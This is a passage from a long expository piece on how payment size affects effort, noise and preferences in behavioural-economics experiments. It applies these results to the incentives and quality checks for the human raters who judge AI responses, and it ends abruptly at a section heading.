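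Very small payments can also worsen performance. Gneezy describes an experiment he ran with Aldo Rustichini in which people answered questions from an IQ test. Those who received a small payment did worse than those who received none, while those who received a larger payment did better than those who received a small one. Economists call this crowding out, because the money displaces people's existing reasons for making an effort. People may also take a low rate as a sign that the task is unimportant.

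### Choking under pressure

A very large reward may make people so tense that they perform badly. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* with 87 residents of a rural town in India. Each person played six games of memory, creativity or physical skill and could win up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, depending on their group. Average spending in rural India was 495 rupees per person per month, so someone in the top group could win most of a month's spending in a single game. Players earned the full amount for a "very good" performance, half for a "good" one and nothing otherwise.

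| Game | "Very good", 4 rupees | "Very good", 40 rupees | "Very good", 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting nine metal pieces into a frame | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Repeating a sequence of lights | 32% | 17% | 3% |
| Recalling the last three digits | 43% | 37% | 21% |
| Steering a ball through a maze | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Throwing balls at a target | 11% | 23% | 7% |
| Rolling a ball between two rods | 21% | 20% | 3% |

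Overall, players earned 35% of the maximum in the lowest-paid group, 37% in the middle group and 20% in the highest.

Performance got worse, but the standard deviation of scores was lower in the 400-rupee group than in the 4-rupee group in all six games. In the frame puzzle, it fell from 65 seconds to 13 because nearly everyone in the 400-rupee group ran out of time at 240 seconds. A researcher who measured only dispersion would have concluded that very high pay had made people less noisy.

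Ariely and colleagues repeated the test with 24 students at MIT, who could earn up to $30 or $300 for each of two four-minute tasks. When the larger sum was on offer, the students alternated between two keys faster but did worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10. In a third experiment, students in Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private and 0.67 in front of an audience, although the pay per anagram was the same.

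Psychologists explain choking in several ways. Roy Baumeister argued that people under pressure start to monitor movements they normally make without thinking, which disrupts those movements. Another explanation is that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal, an idea that goes back to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks. Large rewards may also narrow people's attention or distract them with thoughts of the money.

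The size and scope of the effect are uncertain. Each pay group in India had only about 29 people, and the top group's earnings differed by a statistically significant amount from those of the other two groups combined in only three of the six games. The games also depended heavily on steady hands, quick reactions or memory. The anagram result concerns an audience rather than money, and people may do badly in front of others simply because they feel embarrassed.

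Later evidence is mixed. Gneezy cites a 2014 study by Esther Aarts and colleagues, which found that the mere promise of a bonus can impair people's control over their own thinking, and related work from 2015, 2018 and 2021. But the Nairobi students, who also had about a month's income at stake, did not do significantly worse on any task. They had up to 100 minutes and none used it all, whereas the players in India and at MIT had limited time or attempts. Pressure may therefore harm quick or physical performance more than unhurried judgment, though none of these experiments varied the time limit and the reward together.

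### When an experimenter should pay

In 1999, Camerer and Hogarth offered a deliberately provocative conjecture. They knew of no replicated study in which people violated a theory of rational choice at low stakes, in a way that a rival theory could explain, but followed it at high stakes. Gneezy agrees that even very high incentives fail to eliminate biases, but notes a partial exception. In 2010, Gary Charness and colleagues found that considerably fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, when a right answer earned them a modest sum.

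Gneezy thinks incentives sometimes increase effort and reduce noise, depending on the task and the size of the payment. He would keep payment as the norm in economics but let experimenters omit it where it adds little or confuses people. Clearer instructions or more time may bring similar improvements at a lower cost.

A complicated payment rule can seriously confuse people. Gneezy describes a 2022 experiment by David Danz and colleagues that tested a popular method of paying people to report their beliefs truthfully. The participants already knew the correct probability and only had to report it. When the researchers explained in detail how the payment worked, more than 40% of the reports were false, and only 15% of the participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the researchers left the numbers out of the explanation.

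## Choices with no right answer: gambles, purchases and gifts

Preferring a sure $20 to an even chance of $50 isn't a mistake, and neither is preferring the gamble. People who rate AI responses often face choices like this, with no right answer. Two replies to a request for advice may both be accurate, and unless a guideline settles which is better, the rater has to decide.

When a choice has no right answer, researchers have to infer noise from repeated choices, from the spread of answers across people or from a fitted model. Higher stakes can change which of two gambles someone wants, though they don't change the answer to an arithmetic problem. So when choices shift with the stakes, people may be choosing more carefully, or they may want something different.

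### Gambles for up to $346.50

Holt and Laury (*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, 2002) gave 212 people a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and repeated it several times. In the basic version, the safer gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of winning each gamble's larger prize rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take the safer gamble in the first four rows and the riskier one in the last six.

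Everyone filled in the list at these stakes at the start and again at the end. In between, they filled it in with payoffs 20, 50 or 90 times as large. Some people faced only hypothetical versions of these larger payoffs, some faced only real ones, and many faced both.

| Payoffs | Average safe choices, hypothetical | Average safe choices, real |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | not asked | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
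| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as the real payoffs rose. At 90 times the basic stakes, the safer gamble paid at least $144 and the riskier one could pay as little as $9. Six of the 18 people who faced this list avoided any chance of getting $9. When people returned to the basic list, their choices were close to their first ones, so the larger sums probably changed what they wanted and not just how well they understood the task.

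The evidence on noise is much weaker. In the first basic list, 28 people (13%) switched back to the safer gamble after moving to the riskier one. In the last basic list, 14 people (6.6%) did. The rate was 5.5% at the highest real payoffs, but that is only about two people out of 37. With hypothetical payoffs, it was between 8% and 10%. The largest fall therefore came between two lists with identical stakes, which suggests that practice reduced the switching back.

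However, choices varied more from person to person at higher stakes. The standard deviation of the number of safe choices, calculated from the distributions that Holt and Laury report, rose from about 1.4 at the basic stakes to about 1.6 at 20 times those stakes. People differ in how much large risks worry them, and these differences matter more when the risk is large.

Holt and Laury also fitted a model with a noise parameter, μ:

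P(safer gamble) = U(safer)^(1/μ) / (U(safer)^(1/μ) + U(riskier)^(1/μ))

U is the expected utility of each gamble. Only the ratio of the two utilities matters, so this is the logarithmic formula for proportional noise with 1/μ in place of λ. They estimated μ at 0.134, so a person whose expected utility is 10% higher for the safer gamble picks it about 67% of the time. With a utility curve that allows caution to grow with the stakes, one value of μ fitted the choices well from a few dollars to several hundred. But their estimate can't show whether noise rose or fell with the stakes, because the researchers used the same μ at every level of payoff.

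Much of what the model treats as noise is probably disagreement between people about when to switch, rather than noise within a person. Leaving out everyone who had switched back lowered μ only to 0.110, even though the people who remained had all filled in their lists in an orderly way.

### Ordinary payments and small chances of payment

Most experimenters can't offer $346.50. In 2020, a team of economists tested whether more typical payments make a difference. They had 821 private investors, 244 professional investors and 415 students complete four standard tasks for measuring attitudes to risk, including Holt and Laury's list. Some participants received only a flat fee, while others also received the outcome of one of their choices.

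In 10 of the 12 comparisons (four tasks for three groups), payment made no significant difference to the average choice. The two exceptions were on Holt and Laury's list, where students and professionals were slightly more cautious when they could win money. Payment also had no significant effect on the spread of answers, on how long people took over most tasks or on how often they switched back and forth. About 7% of students and professionals switched more than once, compared with 23% of private investors. The figure was 13% among private investors with a college degree, so education seems to have mattered more than pay.

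However, the payments were a weak incentive. For the students, the riskier gamble in the seventh row was worth about €2.54 more on average than the safer one. The researchers paid for only one of the ten rows in one of four tasks, so the seventh row had a one-in-forty chance of counting. Choosing the riskier gamble in that row therefore raised a student's average winnings by about 6 cents.

A small chance of payment can also change which option people prefer. Anderson, Freeborn and McAlvanah (2019), in *Pay Every Subject or Pay Only Some?*, had 192 students complete similar lists under several payment rules. From the answers, they estimated what sure amount people would value as much as an even chance of $100:

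| Payment rule | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|
| Everyone receives the high payoffs | $22.74 |
| One person in eight receives the high payoffs | $27.24 |
| Everyone receives one eighth of the high payoffs | $30.14 |

People were most cautious under the first rule. They were more cautious with a one-in-eight chance of high payoffs than with certain low payoffs, although both had the same average value.

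The students' ranking by caution also differed between the payment rules, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.76. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the rule affects how people rank as well as how cautious they are on average. But a person's answers vary somewhat even when nothing changes, so some students would have changed rank if they had all completed the same list twice under the same rule.

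### Careless choices that look like caution

In the model that Belzil and Jagelka used to separate effort from taste, the chance of choosing gamble Y is

P(Y) = E × P(prefers Y) + (1 − E) × ½

where E is the chance that someone makes enough effort to choose by preference. The rest of the time, the person in effect tosses a coin.

Suppose a student would prefer the riskier gamble in 20 rows out of 25. If E is 60%, the student picks it about 17 times and looks more cautious than they are. A student who would prefer it in only 5 rows picks it about 8 times and looks bolder than they are. The same carelessness can bias a measure of risk-taking in either direction, depending on the person and the list.

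Belzil and Jagelka separate careless choices from uncertain tastes by looking at which choices are inconsistent. People who aren't sure how much risk they like will waver mainly between gambles they find almost equally attractive, while people who aren't paying attention can go wrong on any choice, and may even pick a gamble that is certain to pay less than the alternative.

The students in their data completed simpler and more complex lists. Almost 90% never reversed a choice within the simpler lists, but two thirds reversed at least one within the complex ones. According to the model, the median student nearly always made enough effort on the simpler lists, but only about 60% of the time on the complex ones. At 60%, someone with a firm preference picks the preferred gamble 80% of the time and gives matching answers on 68% of repeats. The ten people who judged chatbot responses twice also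 gave matching answers 68% of the time, which could reflect firm preferences and frequent inattention as well as weak preferences.

When the model accounted for effort, the median student's taste for risk hardly fluctuated. Earlier studies that did not account for effort estimated fluctuations at least 30 times as large.

Higher stakes increased effort almost only on the complex lists. Belzil and Jagelka measure the stakes by the percentage gap between the two gambles' average payoffs, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that gap raised the median student's chance of making enough effort by 7%. As in Harrison's experiment, wider gaps also made the better gamble easier to spot, so the result doesn't show what multiplying all the payoffs would do.

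### A famous paradox for $400

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that people often make in a way that violates expected utility theory. In both, X is a sum of money.

- **First pair:** Option A pays X for certain. Option B pays five times X with a 10% chance, X with an 89% chance and nothing with a 1% chance.
- **Second pair:** Option A pays X with an 11% chance. Option B pays five times X with a 10% chance.

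The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of X removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, something both options share can't affect the choice between them, so a person should pick A both times or B both times. Many people pick A, the certain X, in the first pair and B in the second. Allais thought this happened because certainty is especially attractive when the sums are large.

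*How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 955 students in Kenya, whose average income was about $110 a month. X was either 100 shillings (about 80 cents) or 10,000 shillings (about $80), so the top prize was about $4 or $400. Students who played for real money made one choice each, and those who faced hypothetical sums made both.

| Stakes | Chose A, first pair | Chose A, second pair | Difference |
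|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Low, hypothetical | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 points |
| High, hypothetical | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 points |

If people followed expected utility theory, the same share would choose A in both pairs. With real money, the difference between the two shares more than doubled when the stakes rose a hundredfold, so the larger sums moved choices further from the theory.

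Gneezy and colleagues argue that higher stakes did not just reduce noise and reveal preferences people already had. Random errors push the share choosing each option towards 50%, so less noise should move the shares away from 50%. But the share choosing A crossed 50% in the first pair and moved towards 50% in the second, from 5% to 32%. Less noise alone could not have caused either change, so many people's preferences must have depended on the size of the prize.

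Students took longer to decide when the real stakes were high, averaging 184 seconds compared with 155 at low stakes, but they agreed less. Two randomly chosen students would have agreed on the first pair 75% of the time at low stakes and 51% at high stakes. On the second pair, agreement would have fallen from 90% to 57%. Most students were happy to risk X for a chance of $4 when X was 80 cents, but they were more divided when X was $80.

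Large sums had a considerable effect even when they were hypothetical. Students' choices at hypothetical high stakes predicted their choices at real high stakes better than their choices at real low stakes did. They also spent almost as long on the hypothetical high-stakes choices as on the real ones. But they underestimated how cautious they would be with real money, especially in the second pair.

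### Snacks and yogurt

Rating AI responses is more like reporting how much one likes a snack than like choosing a gamble. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, tested whether people report such preferences more accurately when the report has consequences. Participants valued snacks on a scale from 0 to 4, then made 200 or 300 choices between pairs of them, with a chance of receiving a snack they had chosen.

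One group rated how much they would like each snack. A second group did the same, but might receive whichever of two randomly drawn snacks they had rated higher. A third group stated how much they would pay for each snack, up to $4, under rules that reward honest answers. The table shows how often people later chose the snack they had valued more highly.

| How people valued the snacks | Laboratory | Online |
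|---|---|---|
| Ratings without consequences | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Ratings that could decide which snack they received | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Willingness to pay | 71.8% | 71.3% |

Giving the ratings consequences did not make them better predictors, and the samples were large enough to rule out much of a benefit. The reported margins of error imply that consequences improved accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points in the laboratory and 2.7 online, at the 95% level. Hascher and colleagues suggest that people may find it easiest to state their true values, enjoy sharing them or feel obliged to do the task properly.

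The willingness-to-pay question did worse, although it involved money. In the laboratory, overstating a snack's value by 50 cents would cost about 3 cents on average if that answer counted. But each answer had only a 1 in 288 chance of counting, so the expected cost was about a hundredth of a cent. Still, participants did not seem less motivated, since they took longer over these answers than over the ratings.

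A better explanation is that people used less of the scale when it stood for dollars. If someone values most snacks at around $1, small fluctuations can reverse their order, so the answers look noisier even if the fluctuations are no larger. When Hascher and colleagues left out pairs with values within half a point of each other, the gap between unpaid ratings and willingness to pay shrank from 6.6 points to 2.5 in the laboratory. The gap hardly changed online, so this can't be the whole explanation.

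Hypothetical purchase decisions can even be less dispersed than real ones. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, reanalysed an experiment in which people could buy an ordinary strawberry yogurt, a light one or neither. When the purchase was hypothetical, people were 18 percentage points more likely to say they would buy a yogurt, and the standard deviation of their decisions about whether to buy was 0.16 lower.

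For a yes-or-no decision, the standard deviation depends only on the share of people who say yes. If that share rises from 73% to 91%, for example, the standard deviation falls from 0.44 to 0.29. The lower dispersion in the yogurt experiment is therefore another way of describing the rise in purchases. When a yogurt is free, it is easy to say yes, so more people make the same choice.

A model fitted to purchases can obscure the same distinction. Suppose a researcher fits the logit formula to choices between yogurts and finds that people respond half as strongly to price when the choice is hypothetical. They may be choosing more randomly, or they may care less about money they won't have to spend. The researcher can check whether their responses to everything else, such as flavour, have also halved. If only the response to price has weakened, more noise can't explain it. If every response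 has halved, people may be choosing more randomly or may care half as much about the purchase as a whole, and the formula gives the same choice probabilities in either case.

### Agreement on the equal split

A question about a hypothetical gift has an especially easy answer. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025), 1,195 people in the UK decided online how to divide £1 with an anonymous stranger. The researchers paid everyone in one group, one person in ten in another and nobody in the third. They expected the third group's hypothetical choices to be the noisiest, because people with nothing to gain or lose might answer carelessly.

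The hypothetical answers varied the least. The average gift was about 42% of the money in all three groups, but people in the hypothetical group were more likely to give half or close to it, by 6 to 10 percentage points in most comparisons. They were also slightly less likely to give away everything or almost everything.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 308 people and £5.

| Group | Average gift out of £5 | Spread of gifts |
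|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid | £1.57 (31%) | Largest |
| One in ten paid | £2.12 (42%) | Smaller |
| Nobody paid | £2.05 (41%) | Smaller |

People gave less, and differed more in how much they gave, when they had £5 for certain than when the money was hypothetical. A one-in-ten chance of £5 led them to behave as they did with hypothetical money.

A simple model shows how removing the stakes can produce agreement. Suppose that people dislike moving away from an equal split but also like money, and that each person gives the share g that maximises

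m(1 − g) − k(g − ½)²

Here m is the value to the giver of keeping the whole sum, and k is how strongly the person feels about fairness. The best gift is ½ − m/(2k), or nothing if that is negative. Take Carla, who has a k of 10, and Dev, who has a k of 2:

| Value of the money (m) | Carla gives | Dev gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |

With nothing at stake, Carla and Dev give the same answer, although Carla cares five times as much about fairness. The answer is respectable, easy to think of and free. Both would give it every time, so repeating the question wouldn't distinguish them. The difference between them appears only when giving costs something.

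The model is only an illustration. Brañas-Garza and colleagues had each person divide the money once, so their results show how widely gifts varied across people, not how noisy each person's choices were. They also mention a reviewer's point that one could have predicted the result from a dislike of inequality. Hypothetical gifts do not always bunch together. In another experiment that Fitzgerald reanalysed, people gave about 9 percentage points more of a €5 sum when it was hypothetical, and their gifts were slightly more dispersed, though the difference in dispersion was not statistically significant.

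Many people also don't realise when a payment is hypothetical. Brañas-Garza and colleagues showed each of 299 people one of three versions of the instructions and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money.

| Instructions | Average estimated chance of real money | Sure that no money was real |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% |
| The payment is "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% |
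| The money is "not real" | 10% | 70% |

Almost everyone passed an attention check, so carelessness doesn't explain the confusion. Because the main experiments used the word "hypothetical", many people in the unpaid groups may have thought they had some chance of being paid. If so, the experiments probably understate the difference between real and imaginary money.

### When a study finds no difference

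Researchers have taken results like those for the 1,480 investors and students as a sign that real stakes may be unnecessary. Fitzgerald gives two reasons for caution.

First, most experimenters want to know the effect of changing something, and that effect can depend on the stakes even when the average answer doesn't. The €5 gift experiment also varied whether people started with the money and gave some away or took it from the other person's envelope. The effect of this wording was about 9.5 percentage points lower when the money was hypothetical, although the estimate was imprecise. In the Nairobi experiment on reasoning errors, by contrast, the average estimate in the anchoring task differed between real and hypothetical stakes, but the effect of the irrelevant number did not. The effect of stakes on the average is therefore a poor guide to their effect on the comparison a researcher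 cares about, or on noise.

Second, studies that compare the spread of answers often report the two standard deviations without a margin of error for the difference. Fitzgerald lists several studies that compared spreads in some way, including Ashton's on bond ratings and a 1992 study by Irwin, McClelland and Schulze. Spreads are hard to estimate, and a difference between two small groups may be due to chance. In the €5 gift experiment, hypothetical stakes raised the standard deviation by 2.3 percentage points, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about 0.7 points to a rise of about 5.3 points.

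Rates of inconsistency have the same problem. About 7% of the 415 students in the investor study switched back and forth on Holt and Laury's list. If the paid and unpaid groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for the difference between them was almost 5 percentage points, so payment could have cut the rate from 9% to 5% without producing a significant result.

### Switching on purpose

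Some people change their answer deliberately, although all of these measures treat inconsistency as error. In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva reported that people switched between gambles even when they knew they were facing the same choice several times in a row. They can't have switched because they forgot their previous answer, which they had given only moments earlier.

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the test with 109 students in Rome and a new set of gambles. Each student first saw every pair of gambles four times, mixed in with other pairs, without being told that pairs would repeat. Later they saw each pair three times in a row, so the repetition was obvious.

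| Pairs | Switching when repeats were scattered | Switching when repeats were consecutive |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34% | 20% |
| Hard | 38% | 27% |

Switching became less common when students could see the repetition, which suggests that some of it was ordinary noise. Three showings also leave fewer chances to switch than four, which may explain part of the drop. But a good deal of switching remained, even for easy pairs. Switching almost disappeared when one gamble was better in every respect, so boredom or careless clicking is unlikely to be the main cause.

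Switching also seems to depend on the person and the pair of gambles. Students who had switched on a pair in the first part did so again about 34% of the time in the second, compared with 19% for those who hadn't. Students switched more when each gamble had a different advantage, for example when one had a better chance of the top prize and the other a lower chance of paying nothing.

The experimenters paid for one randomly drawn choice in each part, so a student who picked A twice and B once was in effect choosing a mixture of the two gambles. Under expected utility theory, the value of the mixture lies between the values of A and B, so a person who follows the theory can't do better by mixing than by always choosing the gamble with the higher value. But the Allais choices show that many people don't follow the theory, and some may switch because they like to spread their bets or dislike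 committing to one side of a difficult trade-off. Others may be close to indifferent, so switching makes almost no difference to them.

The explanations predict different effects of higher stakes. If people switch because they are nearly indifferent and noise has a fixed size, larger payoffs should make them more consistent. If they switch to spread their bets, larger payoffs could leave them switching as often as before or more often, because committing to the wrong gamble would cost more. Manghi and colleagues didn't multiply the payoffs, so their experiment can't show which prediction is right.

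## What preference raters stand to gain or lose

In many of the experiments so far, people could get what they chose, whether it was a snack, a gamble or a share of £5. A rater who compares two replies to a stranger's question about a tax bill doesn't have to rely on the reply or pay the bill. The choice still isn't hypothetical, because a developer may train a model on it and a supervisor may check it.

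Raters have two kinds of stake. The outcome stake is what a rater personally gains or loses from the AI behaviour their rating helps produce. The pay stake is the money, further work or standing they gain or lose depending on how other people judge the rating.

### One rating among many thousands

The journalist Joseph Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies.

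A preference rating can be worth a lot to users as a whole but almost nothing to the rater. Suppose that 100,000 ratings together improve a chatbot by an amount worth $1 to each of its 900 million users. The average rating is then worth $9,000 to users combined, while a rater who also uses the chatbot gains, on average, a thousandth of a cent from each rating they give.

Raters may care about strangers and work carefully for their sake, but they often can't see what their work does. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows Katya, who wrote model answers for the data company Mercor. Her managers called the developer only "the client" and didn't say what the project was for, but she enjoyed the work anyway. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies pool each rater's comparisons with those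 of other raters and often with AI-generated data. As a result, even the developer can't easily trace one rater's influence.

Some raters conclude that their choices don't matter. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor who said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, and who doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. We can't tell from one anonymous contractor how common this is. The reasoning is roughly correct for a single rater, but it would do real damage if many raters followed it.

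### Wages, checks and lost work

*The AI Training Rate Card*, a comparison of platforms by the job board AITraining.jobs, found that on 4 December 2026 advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another, for roles open to US residents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour.

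An hourly wage is the same whichever response the rater prefers, so by itself it doesn't reward careful choices. It can reward them indirectly if careless raters lose their jobs, since a well-paid rater has more to lose. For someone short of money, even a modest wage may be a large stake. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter had relied on public assistance.

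Raters often lose work for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Katya's project paused after she had worked on it for two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Business Insider reports that Mercor ended a project for Meta that employed thousands of contractors, some of whom said they were then offered similar work for less pay. At GlobalLogic, a contractor that employs raters for Google, hundreds of workers lost their jobs in early 2025, according to The Nation (2025).

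This kind of insecurity weakens the incentive to be careful. A rater who earns $1,500 a week and expects the project to last a year would lose up to $78,000 if a reviewer removed them today. If they expect it to end in two weeks, they would lose up to $3,000. The threat of removal also works only if reviewers can recognise careless work.

Much of the checking that Cox describes is for a different problem, contractors who use AI to do the job for them. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. They are instructed to judge the overall pattern and not to reveal what made them suspicious. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. A rater who reads nothing, waits a few minutes and then clicks on the longer response might show none of these signs.

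Developers have also screened raters for agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing raters for InstructGPT (2022), an early model trained on human comparisons. They openly said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so agreement was a reasonable criterion for that purpose. Agreement showed that a rater could predict the researchers' judgments, whether or not the rater shared them.

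Some employers pay per task, which rewards speed. At $1 per comparison, a rater who spends five minutes on each earns $12 an hour, and one who spends two minutes earns $30. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, notes that flat rates can leave careful workers with very low effective wages.

Other employers try to reward speed and quality together. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) hired people to complete office tasks and ranked them every day. Among those whose work passed a quality check, the top quarter earned 1.5 times the base salary and the next quarter 1.25 times. An expert can more easily check whether a spreadsheet is right than whether a rater really preferred one reply to another.

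### People who rate for free

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors ask a question, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They are unpaid and have no supervisor, so their votes have essentially no effect on their income. They care more about the replies than a paid rater does, because they asked the question and may want to use the answer. They also know what they meant by the question.

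By the time users vote on two answers, they already have both. Someone who wants to cook dinner may read two recipes closely, choose one and then vote with little thought, because the vote can affect only the leaderboard and perhaps future models, not the meal. Users have a more direct stake if the conversation continues from the reply they pick, since a poor choice then wastes their time.

Developers have few ways to check volunteers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible for anonymous users. It proposes generating the two replies with two models, one known to be better than the other. A user who often prefers the weaker model's replies is probably careless, but they could also have unusual tastes, or the weaker model could suit their questions better. This method therefore also measures agreement with someone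 else's ranking.

### Checking a preference without an answer key

Two papers from 2025 are about how a company can pay raters to be careful when it can't see how carefully they work. If the task is to say whether a photograph shows a cat, the company can compare the rater's label with the right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that this fails for preferences because two careful people may legitimately prefer different replies. They also explain that the finished model's performance can't show how well any one rater worked, because it is known too late and depends on too many other people.

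In their model, as in Belzil and Jagelka's, a rater considers each comparison carefully with some probability, here called η, and otherwise chooses at random. The company wants to estimate η from a sample of the rater's work.

One option is to have an expert judge the same pairs. Suppose that in every pair, a careful rater and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring response A. They then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a rater who tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. The expert would need to judge a great many pairs to tell the two raters apart.

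Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing the rater some pairs twice. If a careful rater has a small chance δ of guessing on the repeat, the two answers match with probability

P(match) = ½ + ½η(1 − δ)

The table uses a δ of 0.02, which is the value in their main simulations.

| Comparisons the rater considers carefully | Agrees with the expert | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 99% |
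| 80% | 56% | 89% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

In this example, 50 repeated pairs give about as much information as 4,800 expert checks. People often agree more than 70/30 on real pairs, which makes expert checks more useful. Liu, Wang and colleagues used reward models to estimate how divided people would be on the pairs in four datasets. In three of them, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected comparisons to tell careful raters from careless ones with reasonable reliability. If each rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of the work, and someone would also have to check the expert's work.

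The advantage of repeated pairs depends on the assumption that careful people almost always repeat their choices. The ten people who judged chatbot responses to their own queries repeated 68% of their choices after three days. With a δ of 0.02, the formula would imply that they had considered only 37% of the comparisons carefully, even if their choices changed only because their preferences were weak. The company can allow for this by raising δ, but it would have to know how often careful people change their minds about pairs like these.

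The model also assumes that careless raters choose at random, so its formula would count someone who always picks the longer response as perfectly careful. Such habits may be common, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions rather than being random.

### How the bonus contract works

A company that can measure the quality of a rater's work can tie pay to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two contracts. Under a bonus contract, the rater gets a base salary and an extra sum for passing a test. Under a linear contract, pay rises in proportion to the rater's score. Under both, the rater knows the rule and chooses how careful to be by weighing the expected pay against the effort.

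Suppose a company repeats 20 pairs and pays a $10 bonus to any rater who makes the same choice both times on at least 18 of them. The table applies the formula above to different raters.

| How the rater works | Average matches out of 20 | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully every time | 19.8 | 99.9% |
| Carefully 90% of the time | 18.8 | 89% |
| Carefully 80% of the time | 17.8 | 63% |
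| Carefully 50% of the time | 14.9 | 8% |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 0.02% |
| Always picks the longer response | 20 | 100% |

The bonus gives the strongest incentive to people near the threshold. Being careful 90% of the time instead of 80% raises a rater's expected pay by $2.58, but going from 90% to 100% adds only $1.10. A rater who now chooses at random would gain only 83 cents by being careful half the time. Under a linear contract, equal increases in care add equal amounts to expected pay.

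The researchers proved that, as the number of checks grows, the linear contract approaches the ideal case faster than the bonus does. In the ideal case, the company can see exactly how careful the rater is. Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the company's shortfall from the ideal to about 25% of its size under the linear contract and about 44% under the bonus. Under the bonus, more checks make the test more accurate, but they also let a rater ease off to just above the threshold and still be fairly sure of passing. The results assume that raters dislike risk. If they cared only about average pay, a linear contract could reach the ideal even with a very noisy check.

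These results come from a model and from simulations of the contracts based on real preference data. No paid rater worked under either contract.

### Questions with known answers

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose mixing some comparisons on which almost everyone would agree into the raters' work. These golden questions need clear answers, because otherwise a wrong answer might only reflect unusual taste. They must also look like the other comparisons, or raters will take care over them and rush everything else.

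To find such questions, the researchers picked the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

They then hired 90 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Each person was asked to choose the safer response in each of nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Anyone who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like all the others, while for the other 45 they included an instruction to choose a particular response. The table shows how often people chose the response labeled safer in the dataset for the remaining seven pairs.

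| Type of golden question | People who got both right | People who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated better raters from worse ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the obvious questions. The difference is about a quarter of a question per person, and with groups this small it could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the disguised questions influenced people's behavior more, but everyone could earn the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. At most, it shows that the disguised questions were better at identifying people who were already doing well.

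Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a version of their theory in which raters choose their own precision parameter, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full commitment. In this version too, a committed rater with weak preferences would look uncommitted. Golden questions partly avoid this problem because nearly everyone has a strong preference on them. But they test care only on the easiest pairs, where a quick glance may be enough to answer correctly.

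All these schemes pay raters to match a reference, such as their own earlier answer, an expert's answer or a reward model's most confident judgments. This may well lead raters to read more closely and may make their choices more consistent, but it gives them no reason to care what happens to the person who asks the model for advice. If the bonus depends on repeating earlier answers, a rater who checks a drug dose after first seeing an item and corrects their answer the second time helps users but loses a match, while a rater who writes down every answer and copies it later collects the bonus.

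Paying for accuracy also becomes expensive when mistakes are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses people who correct an AI system's output. Suppose checking an answer takes effort worth 10 cents and catches every error. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time, so an employer must pay $10 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer must pay $100. The paper proves that pay must grow without limit as errors disappear, even if pay depends on agreement with other people's answers.

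### Experiments on crowd work

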